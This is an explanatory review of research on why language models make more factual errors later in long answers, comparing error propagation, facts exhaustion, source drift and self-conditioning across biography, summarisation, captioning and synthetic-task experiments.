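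How much this result shows depends on the type of error inserted. An error is incidental if the rest of the answer doesn't rely on it. For example, if Harrison Ford had been born a year later, his films would be the same, and only a claim about his age might need to change. A wrong profession is not incidental, because the employers, works and awards in the rest of the biography all depend on it. In the prime-number experiment, the whole explanation depended on the first word.

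The instructions for changing the sentence almost guaranteed that the errors would be incidental, because they asked for small mistakes in places, dates or minor career details and ruled out changes to the main point. If one of the 58.6 later claims depended on the altered fact, and the model got that claim wrong every time because of the change, average precision would fall by only 1.7 points. If the model did so a third of the time, precision would fall by less than 0.6 points. With 183 biographies, chance variation in the difference between the two versions would be about 0.4 points (one standard error) even if every claim were independent. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a small mistake doesn't make the rest of a biography generally unreliable, but it provides very little evidence about the claims that do depend on the mistake.

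In the paper's printed example, GPT-4o didn't rely on the error, though it could have. The changed sentence placed the radio presenter Mike Trivisonno in Cincinnati instead of Cleveland. GPT-4o's next sentence gave his show's station as WTAM 1100 in Cleveland, and the biography ended by calling him one of that city's best-known radio personalities, without ever pointing out the contradiction. GPT-4o had evidently learned a good deal about Trivisonno, and it might have been less likely to return to the correct facts on a subject it had learned less about. The prompt also supplied the opening sentence and instructed GPT-4o to include only accurate information, so the test differs somewhat from a model continuing from its own mistake.

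A fairer test would count the later claims that depend on the error separately from the rest. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) traces such links in research agents, which search for information over many steps and then write a report. It connects a later error to an earlier one if the later claim follows from the earlier error or if the agent acted on that error. In the systems from Google and OpenAI, more than 57% of the errors that began chains of linked errors came in the first third of the work. Such a link shows that two errors are related, but the agent might have made the second one even without the first.

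Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, collected 111 wrong answers from three models, all with further claims after the first wrong fact. When they replaced that fact with the correct one and had the model write the rest again, the share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. This drop isn't comparable to the half-point effect in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, because it is in the share of answers with any later error, while theirs is in the share of claims that are correct.

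Two controls make the result harder to explain as simple error propagation. Replacing the wrong fact with a different wrong fact worked about as well as correcting it, so the benefit didn't depend on the new fact being true. When Sadi and colleagues asked for the fact separately, the models got it right for only 2 of the 111 answers. The first error came from missing knowledge, as facts exhaustion would suggest, yet changing the text still affected whether more errors followed. Error propagation and facts exhaustion can therefore each partly explain the errors in the same answer.

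Enough incidental errors may also do harm. Amit and colleagues found that corrupting earlier output made later output less accurate, even in a DNA task where no unit depends on another. Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, typically changed one small fact.

### More text before the same section

Another possibility is that models make more mistakes simply because they have more text to keep track of. To test this, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o write about 100 to 500 words on a person's early or personal life, then 200 words on their career. They checked only the career section.

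GPT-4o's precision hardly changed. It was 92.50% after early-life sections of about 100 words and 92.26% after about 400 words. After personal-life sections, it was 92.49% at about 150 words and 92.79% at about 450. The shortest opening was about 100 words long, so the experiment can't rule out a drop in precision that appears very early and then levels off, as Amit and colleagues found in their DNA task. But it shows that hundreds of extra words on another subject did no measurable harm to GPT-4o's precision.

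The same experiment is also evidence against error propagation, arguably better evidence than the flipped sentence. In another part of the study, GPT-4o wrote 400-word passages about early life and personal life, and only 82.49% of the claims were correct. If the opening sections here were about as accurate, roughly one in six claims in the longer ones was false. The model made these many mistakes itself, yet the career section was no worse. Most of them would have been incidental to the person's career, however, since a wrong childhood home or number of siblings has little bearing on later jobs. The experiment doesn't show what happens when the first section gets the career itself wrong.

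### One topic or two

The main evidence for facts exhaustion comes from comparing long answers on one topic with answers that switch topics halfway. In the single-topic version, GPT-4o wrote about 400 words on a person's early life and, in a separate answer, about 400 words on their career. In the two-topic version, it wrote one answer with about 200 words on each topic and another with the topics in reverse order. The two versions therefore had about the same answer length and the same total number of words on each topic.

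The two-topic answers were more accurate for every pair of topics, by 2.25 to 2.86 percentage points. Precision rose from 86.02% to 88.27% for early life and career, and from 82.49% to 85.35% for early life and personal life. Both versions had the same total length, so length can't explain the gain. Zhao and colleagues attribute it to GPT-4o using up its reliable facts when it wrote about only one topic, then filling the remaining space with doubtful ones.

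However, the comparison may count some facts twice in the two-topic version, because the two 200-word passages about someone's career came from separate answers to almost the same request. GPT-4o could give the same facts in both, and it would be most likely to repeat the easiest ones. In the single-topic version, it had to give new facts instead. Counting each distinct claim only once would show how much of the gain comes from this repetition.

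In effect, the experiment compares 200 words on a topic with 400 words on it. If the first half of a 400-word passage was as accurate as a 200-word passage, the second half must have been less accurate. For early life and career, accuracy would have been about 88.3% in the first half and 83.8% in the second. Facts exhaustion predicts such a drop, but so does error propagation within a topic. A wrong school near the start of a passage about childhood could lead to wrong teachers and classmates later, and changing the subject after 200 words would prevent some of those errors too. The gain therefore shows that staying on one topic makes an answer less accurate but doesn't show why, so the case against error propagation has to rest on the other experiments.

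Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't observe GPT-4o's knowledge directly, so they infer from its answers that it has run out of reliable facts. They also say that the findings need testing on more models. All of their results except the autocorrelations come from an August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

### When the prompt chooses the facts

If accuracy falls because models give their least reliable facts last, it should fall less when the prompt specifies which facts to give and in what order. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, tested 16 open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on 600 topics. They asked five factual questions about each topic, both together in one long prompt and separately.

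Accuracy in the long answers fell from 51.3% for the first requested fact to 30.1% for the fifth. The models couldn't put the easy facts first, and five facts are too few to exhaust a model's information about a well-known topic. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues suggest that keeping track of several requests makes it progressively harder to retrieve the right fact.

However, OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the questions from Wikipedia articles and may have started with the best-known facts. If so, the fifth question would be harder wherever it appeared. Comparing accuracy on the fifth question in a long prompt with accuracy on the same question asked alone would settle this, but the study compares the two formats by model, not by position.

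Its overall comparison partly supports both sides. For roughly three-quarters of the facts, models were either right in both formats or wrong in both, and in most of those cases they were wrong, so much of the trouble with the long answers was missing knowledge. But all except the two smallest models did better when they got the questions one at a time. Missing knowledge therefore can't explain every error in a long answer, because some concern facts that the model can give in a short one.

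Obaid ul Islam and colleagues also report what they call momentum. Accuracy was 57% after four correct answers in a row but only 24% after three wrong ones. They take this as confirmation of snowballing, but a mix of easy and hard topics could produce the same pattern. Half of the topics came from Wikipedia's most viewed pages and half from its least viewed. Suppose a model answers each question correctly 60% of the time on half of the topics and 20% of the time on the other half, and that no answer affects another. After three wrong answers, there is an 89% chance that the topic is a hard one ($0.8^3/(0.8^3 + 0.4^3)$), so the next answer has a 24% chance of being correct. After four correct answers, the next has about a 60% chance. These made-up accuracy rates come close to both reported figures without any error propagation.

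A more direct test of facts exhaustion would combine the two methods. Researchers could take the false claims from the last part of GPT-4o's 500-word biographies and ask the model about each fact in a new session, with neutral wording such as "In what year did Kakru become chief justice in Andhra Pradesh?" If the model usually got these wrong, missing knowledge would be the better explanation. If it usually got them right, something about writing the long answer must have caused the errors, and changing the earlier text could show whether mistakes in it were responsible.

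## Where errors fall in an answer and the drift away from the source

Human annotators for *FActScore* checked biographies that InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI wrote about 183 people. For all three systems, they found less support for claims near the end than for claims near the start. The paper suggests this happens both because errors propagate and because models tend to put the best-known facts first.

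The annotations also give a rough count of linked errors. Annotators could mark a claim as irrelevant, and for InstructGPT and ChatGPT this nearly always meant that the claim depended on an earlier unsupported one. Such claims made up about 14% of the claims in InstructGPT's biographies and 10% in ChatGPT's. As with the linked errors in research agents, this dependence doesn't prove that the first error caused the second.

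PerplexityAI, by contrast, searched the web before answering, so it relied less on what it had learned in training. A third explanation applies to tasks like this, where the model has a source to follow, such as a document to summarise or an image to describe. As the answer grows, the model may rely more on its own text and less on the source. Researchers usually look for this drift in the model's attention, the mechanism that weights each earlier token when the model produces the next one.

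### Answers without a source

*Know When To Stop* (2024) found that several Llama 2 models tended to give correct facts about a topic first and incorrect ones later. It calls this semantic drift and measures it by how cleanly the correct facts in a paragraph separate from the incorrect ones. The term describes the pattern of errors and doesn't imply that attention causes it.

The pattern isn't universal. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) found no systematic rise in false claims towards the end of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to questions about subjects that Wikipedia doesn't cover. The result covers only answers of up to 12 claims, because there were too few longer ones to test, whereas the *FActScore* biographies averaged 26 to 41 claims. The shorter length may not fully explain the difference, since Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-4o's accuracy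 dropped straight after the first sentence. Llama may also have lacked facts it could state reliably at the start of its answers, because the subjects were so obscure.

### Summaries of long documents

Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, asked four models to summarise Wikipedia articles of about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They requested short summaries of 100 to 200 words and long ones whose length increased with the article's length. A model then split each summary into claims, and a separate checker scored from 0 to 1 how well each part of the article supported each claim, with each claim keeping its highest score. This score measures whether the source supports a claim (faithfulness), not whether the claim is true.

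Yang and colleagues divided each summary into five equal parts, or bins. If $b_1$ to $b_5$ are the average scores of the parts, their sensitivity measure is

$$100\left(\frac{b_1+b_2+b_3+b_4}{4}-b_5\right)$$

A positive sensitivity means the last fifth is less faithful than the rest. In the main text, the faithfulness of Llama-3.1-8B's long summaries of 8,000-token articles falls from 0.76 in the first fifth to 0.61 in the last, with a sensitivity of 10.8. However, the appendix gives these same figures for GPT-4o mini, and for Llama it gives a fall from 0.74 to 0.67, with a sensitivity of 9.0. One of the labels must be wrong. Both versions show a drop, but its size and shape differ.

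The table below uses the appendix's labels and averages the scores over all eight article lengths.

| Model | First fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Last | Sensitivity, long summaries | Sensitivity, short summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 8.3 | 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 7.2 | 5.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 8.3 | 9.7 |
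| Mistral-7B | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.7 | 4.8 |

GPT-4o mini's scores fall steadily, as expected if the model gradually drifts away from the article. Llama's scores hardly change until the last fifth of the summary. Mistral's long summaries show almost no drop on average, although the last fifth scored about five points lower than the rest at two of the eight article lengths.

The decline in short summaries is hard to explain by drift. Yang and colleagues say the decline is more severe in long summaries, with sentence scores dropping below 0.6 in the longest ones, but their sensitivity measure shows this pattern only for Llama and Qwen. GPT-4o mini's drop was slightly larger in short summaries, and Mistral's appeared mainly there. For articles of about 7,000 tokens, GPT-4o mini's short summaries averaged 172 words and its long ones 925. After 172 words, a model has little of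 its own text to attend to and is unlikely to have run out of material from an article of that length.

The way summaries end may therefore matter more than their length. Summaries often end with a general conclusion, and a claim that draws on several passages may not score high against any single one, even if the article as a whole supports it. The checker's faithfulness scores could then drop at the end of a summary even if errors are no more common there. These scores are also not percentages of correct claims. Another checker, based on GPT-4, rated the faithfulness of Llama's long summaries at 79% to 87%.

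Yang and colleagues tested whether all summaries get worse towards the end by comparing Llama's summaries of news articles with summaries written by people. Llama's scores fell below 0.6 in the final part, while the human scores dipped in the middle and then recovered, which shows that a summary doesn't have to get worse towards the end. But if the human summaries didn't close with a general conclusion, the checker would have been less likely to mark them down.

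Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024), in *From Single to Multi*, found a similar pattern when five models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B, summarised up to ten documents at once. Errors were more common later in the summaries, regardless of the number of documents. But an error meant any point that didn't match one of the expected points on the requested topic. In a manual check of more than 700 points, most errors were off-topic, repetitive or too general rather than plainly false. The models had to list the relevant points without being told how many there were, so they may have given the good ones first and then padded the list, which would be closer to facts exhaustion than to drift.

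### What the attention measurements show

To look for a cause, Yang and colleagues divided the article and summary into blocks of 100 tokens and averaged the attention weights between each block and the first, middle and last sentences of the summary. In Llama, the weights for the last sentence were nearly four times as high as for the other two, while in Mistral they were similar for all three. Yang and colleagues conclude that more attention to previously generated text goes with a higher risk of hallucination.

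This is only a correlation, because the researchers didn't change the attention weights to see whether the errors changed too. The causation could be reversed, with a model attending to its own summary because it has found nothing more to use in the article. The type of sentence could also explain both results. When a model writes a sentence that sums up the summary, it would naturally attend to that summary, and a checker that looks for a single supporting passage may give the sentence a low score.

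Mistral's long summaries show that writing one token at a time doesn't by itself make the ending less faithful. In these summaries Mistral, unlike Llama, showed neither the shift in attention nor the drop in faithfulness, which fits the attention explanation. But the two models differ in many other ways, including their training. If Mistral copied more from the article, for example, its attention would stay on the article and its claims would score well, though the attention pattern would not be what prevented the errors. The attention explanation would also need to account for why Mistral's short summaries got worse at the end when its long ones mostly did not.

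Sadi and colleagues came closer to testing attention as a cause. They compared five pairs of models with the same training data and similar sizes. Each pair had one model that uses attention (Pythia) and one that doesn't (Mamba). The models without attention were less likely to adopt misleading information from the context, but they failed just as often when recalling facts from memory. Attention therefore seems to affect whether a mistake in the context reaches the answer. The experiment doesn't show that attending to an accurate summary makes a model neglect the document.

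### Summarising in chunks

Yang and colleagues tried four ways to reduce the drop, using Llama and articles of about 7,000 tokens. The most effective was BooookScore, which splits the article into chunks of 2,048 tokens, has the model summarise each one, and then merges the summaries. The others were MInference, which makes attention sparser; LongWriter, a version of Llama trained to write long texts; and AdaCAD, which adjusts token probabilities to favour the source.

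| Method | Average of first four fifths | Last fifth | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B alone | 0.74 | 0.64 | 10.3 |
| Chunks (BooookScore) | 0.77 | 0.75 | 2.0 |
| MInference | 0.76 | 0.69 | 7.0 |
| LongWriter | 0.77 | 0.70 | 6.5 |
| AdaCAD | 0.80 | 0.64 | 15.8 |

Sensitivity can mislead as a measure of success. AdaCAD has the worst value, but only because it made the first four-fifths of the answer more faithful and left the last fifth unchanged. LongWriter's value looks better than Llama's partly because its score had already fallen to 0.63 in the fourth bin. Chunking does well on either measure, since it raised the last fifth by 11 points and lowered the first fifth by only one point.

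The success of chunking doesn't identify the cause of the drop, however. With chunking, the model reads and writes less at a time, and it summarizes the last part of the article without seeing any earlier summary. It also has to cover that part, which gives it specific material for the end of the final summary. Chunking would therefore help whether the cause was drift or a lack of material. Yang and colleagues describe it as a workaround, because it doesn't make models any better at writing a long summary directly from a long document.

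### Image captions

The attention explanation came to summarisation from research on image captions. *NoLan* (2026) cites an earlier method, M3ID, whose developers found that models rely less on the image and make more errors as they generate more text. *NoLan*'s own figures are less clear, because its indicator of hallucination fell unevenly from 1.36 at the first token to 0.42 at the thirteenth, and thirteen tokens are often less than a sentence.

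In *From Token Correction to Claim Admission*, Han, Cho and Hong (2026) counted errors by position in 1,500 captions from LLaVA-1.5, an older open model. They treated each sentence as a claim and used an automatic checker to compare the objects mentioned with those known to be in the image.

| Position of claim | Object mentions that were false | Claims with a false object, among those naming objects |
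|---|---|---|
| First | 4.12% | 6.67% |
| Second | 6.81% | 10.47% |
| Third | 9.74% | 13.60% |
| Fourth or later | 17.92% | 19.90% |

The average caption had 3.3 claims, so many had no fourth claim. If crowded or confusing images lead to longer captions, part of the rise comes from comparing different sets of images at different positions. Following the same captions from one position to the next would avoid this.

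Han and colleagues also have a way to measure how much a claim depends on the image. Let $\ell$ be the average log-probability of the tokens in claim $c_t$, $I$ the image, $I_0$ a blank input, $x$ the prompt and $h_t$ the preceding text. The score is

$$E(c_t) = \ell(c_t \mid I, x, h_t) - \ell(c_t \mid I_0, x, h_t)$$

If the difference between a claim's probability with and without the image is near zero, the model would have been about as likely to write the claim without seeing the image. Plotting this difference by position in the answer would test for drift more directly than attention weights can, because it compares the model's output with and without the source.

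Han and colleagues used the score to cut captions short. They always kept the first claim and stopped at the first later claim that scored below 0.25. This halved the share of captions with a false object, from 21.93% to 10.87%. The share of object mentions that were false fell much less, from 7.07% to 5.77%, so much of the benefit came from the captions being shorter.

The best evidence about what causes false objects in captions comes from Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*. They tested three models, including LLaVA-1.5, on 500 images. In one test, they cropped each image to about a third of its area. In another, they added two sentences describing the image to the prompt and asked the model for other details. Both changes made false objects appear earlier in the answer, and adding more description moved them earlier still.

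The extra description could have drawn the model's attention away from the image, as the drift explanation predicts, but cropping can't work that way because it adds no text. Zheng and colleagues think both changes leave the model with fewer objects that it can recognise and hasn't mentioned, so it starts inventing objects sooner. This is much like facts exhaustion, with the image in place of the model's memory. Error propagation is a poor explanation for either result, because neither change adds a mistake to the model's input.

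When Zheng and colleagues used five different prompts for each image, about 70% of the false mentions were of objects that appeared in more than one of the five answers. The text before each false object varied from answer to answer, so most of these errors probably depended more on the image and the model's tendencies than on any particular earlier sentence.

### Newer models

The newest models with data on where errors fall in an answer are GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from 2025. In *HalDec-Bench* (Saito, Shinoda and colleagues, 2026), human annotators checked captions from these and older models sentence by sentence. Every model made relatively few errors in the first sentence. Errors were most common in the second to fourth sentences and became less common again after the sixth. Comparable data for models released in 2026 doesn't seem to be available yet.

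The late improvement doesn't contradict the rise in LLaVA-1.5's captions, most of which ended before the sixth sentence. Saito and colleagues suggest that late sentences are often general closing remarks, which contain few details to get wrong. The summary checker may have penalised this kind of sentence, so the choice of checker could affect whether an answer appears to get worse at the end. The evidence for GPT-5 alone is limited because only about 145 of its 2,228 sentences (6.5%) contained an error, and its captions averaged 4.5 sentences.

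Saito and colleagues also found a position bias in automatic checkers. Vision models gave higher scores to sentences from the start of a caption, whether or not they were correct, even though the models scored each sentence separately and without information about its position. Using such a checker to measure accuracy by position would make openings look more accurate than they are. The text checker used for the summaries works differently and may not have this bias.

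### Which findings apply to answers from memory

A model writing a biography from memory has no document or image to drift away from, so the attention results can't explain why later claims in such biographies are worse. Sadi and colleagues' finding that removing attention did not improve recall supports this. The attention results could still apply to a chatbot that searches the web before writing, as PerplexityAI did.

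The cropped images may be more relevant because they show errors starting earlier when a model has less reliable material to use. A biography of an obscure person may go wrong sooner for the same reason.

Chunking has no exact equivalent without a source, though a user could ask for each section of a biography in a new session. This would probably help only if the opening contained a mistake that the later section depended on, because GPT-4o's career sections were about as accurate after a long opening as after a short one.

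## Experiments that change the earlier text

If early errors cause later ones, adding errors to the earlier text should make later claims less accurate, and removing errors should make them more accurate. Under facts exhaustion, either edit should make little difference. Drift away from a source depends on the amount of earlier text, not its accuracy. Editing an answer partway through can therefore distinguish these explanations, as long as the edit doesn't change the subject or length.

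Biographies are difficult to use in such experiments because changing one claim can change which claims would sensibly follow, and an automatic checker then has to check the resulting text. In Zhao and colleagues' study, the checker may have made mistakes about as often as GPT-4o did, on roughly one claim in ten.

### Tasks with one correct answer

Amit and colleagues avoid both problems with SALT, a benchmark in which a program generates each question and its only correct answer. The six main tasks include multiplying matrices, predicting the output of a Python function and listing every word of a certain kind in a passage. In the DNA task, the model swaps A with T and C with G throughout a sequence, which requires no knowledge of biology.

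The benchmark has 1,748 questions, and their answers contain 54,797 units, such as one number in a matrix. More than half come from the DNA task. A unit is correct only if it exactly matches the unit at the same position in the true answer, so nobody has to judge whether a claim is supported.

Exact answers matter because a checker's mistakes can distort the results. Amit and colleagues calculate that if 10% of the labels were wrong at random, a perfect ranking would appear to have an AUROC of 0.90. Non-random mistakes could do more harm here. A checker that often failed on obscure subjects would wrongly mark several neighbouring claims as false, which would look like one error leading to another.

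Matching by position can make a single omission look like a long run of errors. If a passage mentions red, blue, green and white, and the model writes "red green white", then "green" and "white" both count as wrong because the model left out "blue". When Amit and colleagues allowed for such shifts, measured accuracy rose, especially on the logic task. They argued that a correct value in the wrong place is still a mistake, which is reasonable for a matrix, and kept strict matching for their main results.

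### Errors that go together

Across the benchmark, models were more accurate early in an answer than later. Answers with no errors so far usually stayed correct, but when 15% of the earlier units were wrong, the next unit was correct only about half the time. The pattern was weaker for the Python task and stronger for the Kronecker product, another operation on matrices.

This result doesn't show that the earlier errors caused the later ones. A weak model or a hard question would produce errors both early and late, and skipping one unit would put every later unit in the wrong place. The same caution applies to the finding that reasoning models were no more resilient to earlier mistakes than ordinary models. A reasoning model often works out its answer before writing it down, so several wrong units in the final answer may all come from one mistake in the reasoning.

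### Corrupting and repairing DNA answers

To test cause and effect, Amit and colleagues edited the models' own answers to the DNA task. They chose a target unit and changed some of the units before it, keeping the question and the number of earlier units the same. A corruption replaced a correct unit with a random wrong one, and a repair replaced a wrong unit with the correct one. The model then wrote the target unit again, and the researchers compared it with the one the model had written after the unedited text.

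The experiment covered 4,910 original texts, each with several edited versions, for a total of 51,260 cases. The table gives the effects on the chance that the next unit is correct. The slope is roughly the difference in that chance between when all the earlier units are correct and when all are wrong.

| Earlier units compared | Adjusted for the other measure? | Slope, in points | Average effect of repairs | Average effect of corruptions |
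|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | No | 42 | +11.7 | −23.1 |
| All | Yes | 37 | +8.3 | −21.4 |
| Last ten | No | 29 | +6.3 | −23.8 |
| Last ten | Yes | 19 | +2.5 | −16.4 |

Corrupting the earlier text did two to seven times as much harm as repairing it did good. There was probably enough to repair, since models got only 37.8% of the DNA units right on average, but a correct history may be of limited use to a model that can't do the task reliably. If the same were true of biographies, correcting an early mistake would help less than the damage from inserting one suggests.

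After adjustment, the correctness of all the earlier text had about twice the effect of the correctness of the last ten units (37 points compared with 19). But these figures compare shares of correct units, and a given share of the whole text contains many more units than the same share of the last ten. With 60 earlier units, an error near the beginning lowers the overall share by 1/60 and the next unit's accuracy by about 0.6 points. An error in the last ten units also lowers the recent share by 1/10, so it reduces the next unit's accuracy by about 2.5 points in total. A recent error therefore matters about four times as much as an old one, and the older errors matter more in total only because there are more of them. This calculation is rough because the measured effects aren't linear.

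Accuracy also fell as the answer got longer, even after Amit and colleagues adjusted for earlier errors. The fitted curve dropped by 43 points in total, with 95% of that drop occurring within about the first 67 units. They conclude that length has a limited effect and that earlier errors are the main cause of cascading failure.

Their own curves make the second part of that conclusion less certain. With entirely correct earlier text, the predicted chance of a correct unit fell from 92% at the start of the answer to 23% at the longest lengths. With entirely wrong text, it fell from 25% to 2%. Length therefore made a larger difference than correctness did in the longest answers. The curve was also almost bound to level off, because accuracy can't fall below zero. Amit and colleagues didn't vary length experimentally, and they describe this part of the result as an association.

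### Errors with nothing to defend

In the DNA task, each correct unit depends only on the matching part of the input. One wrong letter doesn't make another more plausible, the way wrongly calling a number "not prime" makes a list of false factors more plausible. So when corrupting earlier output lowers later accuracy, the new errors can't be explained as justifications for an earlier answer.

Self-conditioning could explain the effect instead. A model learns to continue the text it is given, and a sequence full of mistakes is usually followed by more mistakes. The earlier letters may also act as worked examples. If many of them break the rule in the prompt, they are evidence that the rule is different or doesn't always apply.

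Another possible explanation is that the model loses track of its position in the input. To write the sixtieth letter, it has to find the sixtieth letter of the input, and it could do this using the letters it has just written. Random changes to those letters would make this method less reliable even if the model could still apply the rule perfectly. The strong effect of recent errors fits this explanation. Numbering the letters in the question and the answer would help distinguish it from self-conditioning, since the model could then track its position without relying on the letters themselves.

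Amit and colleagues also point out that their random changes differ from the errors that models naturally make. The experiment shows that false earlier text can make later text worse even when the two aren't logically connected. It doesn't show how much of the decline in ordinary answers comes from this effect.

### Self-conditioning in a running sum

The running-sum task of Sinha and colleagues is easier to interpret, because the model doesn't have to search for its place in a long sequence. The prompt contains a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the user names a word and the model adds its number to the total. Almost all the models got the first step right, and when tested on one skill at a time, they looked up numbers and added pairs of numbers almost perfectly. Even so, Qwen3-32B, the best of the smaller models, completed 15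 turns without a mistake in less than half of its attempts.

To find out why models become less accurate over many turns, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier replies with ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, the smaller models were less accurate than at the start, so length alone reduced their accuracy. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors increased. A correct addition to a wrong total still counted as correct, so the fall doesn't just reflect one wrong number carried forward.

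Larger models solved only the first problem. DeepSeek-V3, Kimi-K2 and the largest Qwen3 model, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but errors in the history still made them less accurate. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this is a side effect of in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. A larger model is better at following patterns in its context, including patterns of mistakes.

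Thinking, in which a model trained by reinforcement learning reasons before each reply, removed the effect of earlier errors in the Qwen3 models tested. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier reply was wrong. Ordinary chain-of-thought prompting did not remove the effect in Gemma 3 models, but that comparison is less well controlled because Sinha and colleagues had to write the flawed reasoning in the history themselves.

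They offer two explanations for why thinking helps. Reinforcement learning may make a model less inclined to continue the existing pattern, or it may help that the software deletes the model's earlier reasoning after each turn. The reasoning they inspected didn't refer back to earlier replies. If that was generally true, the models must have added up the numbers again from the user's messages, so a wrong total in the history couldn't affect them. A model writing a biography could do something similar by recalling each fact from the person's name, but its prompt has no list of correct facts to work from.

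### Checking the history or hiding it

Asking a model to check its own earlier work was much less effective. Sinha and colleagues told models to verify the previous total before each update and recalculate it if necessary. Gemma 3 models improved at first, but the checking used so much text that they ran out of room and failed sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

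Hiding most of the history worked better. The researchers showed Gemma 3 12B only its most recent turns, and the fewer turns they showed it, the longer it stayed accurate. This is consistent with self-conditioning, because a shorter history contains fewer errors. But Gemma 3 12B is a small model, so a long history may have reduced its accuracy even without errors. Comparing long and short histories that were both free of errors would show how much of the gain came from having less text and how much came from having fewer errors.

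The running sum is ideal for this method because the model needs only the previous total. A biography depends on more of the earlier text. A model given only its last two sentences might repeat an award from the first paragraph or use "he" for the wrong person. Giving it a short list of topics already covered instead would prevent some repetition without keeping every doubtful claim in the context.

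Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in the records of AI agents that failed their tasks. They judged that about 20% of failures in GAIA (a test of general assistants), 33% in WebShop (online shopping) and 48% in ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based simulation) resembled it. These figures depend on interpretation, because an agent that repeats a failed action may be influenced by its earlier mistake or may be unable to find a better action.

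### One wrong value that never goes away

A single error can also persist without making the model less reliable. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B process a series of records with thinking turned off. Part of the task was to number each record, which the model did for 8,000 steps without a mistake. Serval then added 10 to one of the numbers in the model's history and let the model continue.

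In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number without correcting it. Every later number was therefore wrong, although the model still added one each time as instructed. Those later steps would all be correct under the scoring method that Sinha and colleagues used for their sums. This is error propagation rather than self-conditioning, because the model didn't become more likely to make a new mistake. Similarly, a wrong birth date could make a person's stated age wrong at each later event.

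When Serval put the correct number in front of every message, the model returned to it within two steps in all 20 runs. A single reminder was less dependable. In another experiment, a block of irrelevant text before each message made the numbering fail in 15 of 20 runs, even though nobody had altered the history. Serval gave one correct reminder after the first error in a comparable set of runs, 15 of which had such an error. The numbering never recovered in five of those, and it recovered and then failed again in four others. It recovered and stayed correct in four. (The other two recovered only briefly or ended too soon to tell.)

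With a reminder at every step, the model made no numbering errors, even with the irrelevant text. However, the reminders came from a program that always had the right number, and nothing comparable exists for most facts in a biography. These results also come from one small model and a task in which it is explicitly told to carry a number forward.

Serval's exploratory results include a case in which the error rate rose even when the model had made no earlier mistakes. The model also had to recognise records it had already seen. Counting only steps with an error-free history, it made 3 mistakes in 2,682 steps before step 200 and 5 in 385 steps after it. A second machine gave a similar result. The later part of the task was probably harder because it included repeats from much further back, and there were very few errors. Still, a rising error rate can have other causes even when models do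 copy their mistakes.

### False text that does no harm

False text in the context can raise accuracy. In *HIVE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models either a faithful or a hallucinated description of the material in a question, then compared the models' accuracy. On text-only tasks, the hallucinated description raised accuracy in 20 of 35 comparisons and lowered it in the other 15. Most differences were small, though o3 lost 13.8 points on a chemistry test. With images, hallucinated captions raised accuracy in 14 of 16 comparisons, by as much as 17 points.

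This surprising result may be partly explained by how broadly He and colleagues define "hallucinated", which includes speculative details that a checker can't verify. If a caption of a diseased leaf guesses the disease, a checker may mark it as hallucinated even when the guess is right, and a correct guess would help the model. The descriptions were also in the prompt, not in the model's own unfinished answer. The study is therefore weak evidence about snowballing, but it counts against the idea that any unsupported statement makes a model generally less accurate.

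### Rejecting errors during writing

If false statements do lead to more false statements, catching them before the model continues should help. *Building Reliable Long-Form Generation via Hallucination Rejection Sampling* (Li, Channing and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called SHARS that does this. A detector examines each new segment of the answer. If the detector flags a segment as a hallucination, the software discards that segment and has the model try again, so only accepted segments stay in the preceding text. *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (Varshney, Yao and colleagues, 2023) had earlier proposed validating the parts of an answer in which the model has low confidence.

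According to Papernotes, a website that summarises research papers, SHARS works sentence by sentence and raises factual precision on FActScore by about 20–26% without reducing the amount of factual information. This improvement could occur even if errors never affected later claims, because the method removes false sentences directly.

Suppose each sentence has a chance $p$ of being false, the detector catches a share $d$ of false sentences, and it wrongly rejects a share $a$ of true ones. If every attempt is independent, the share of accepted sentences that are false is

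$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d)+(1-p)(1-a)}$$

With $p = 0.2$, $d = 0.7$ and $a = 0.1$, rejection lowers the share of false sentences from 20% to about 8%. All of that gain comes from filtering, because trying again doesn't give the model facts it never learned. If the model knows so little about the subject that 90% of its sentences are false, the same detector still leaves 75% of the accepted sentences false.

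To find out whether later claims improve, researchers would need to turn the detector off after the first correction. They could let the model continue once from the false sentence and once from its replacement, then compare only the claims that follow. They should also replace some true sentences, to check whether any change to the text affects later claims. In the closest test, by Sadi and colleagues, a different wrong fact reduced later errors about as much as the correct one, so removing a falsehood may explain little of the improvement.

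Rejection also depends on the detector, and the signals that take the least compute may not be accurate enough. *Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation* (2025) found that a model's token probabilities and their entropy, or how spread out they are, were no better than guessing at separating true from false claims in long answers. Papernotes describes the SHARS detector as an improved form of semantic entropy, which measures how much several sampled statements differ in meaning. Sampling several versions of each sentence takes more compute and still won't catch a mistake the model makes every time.

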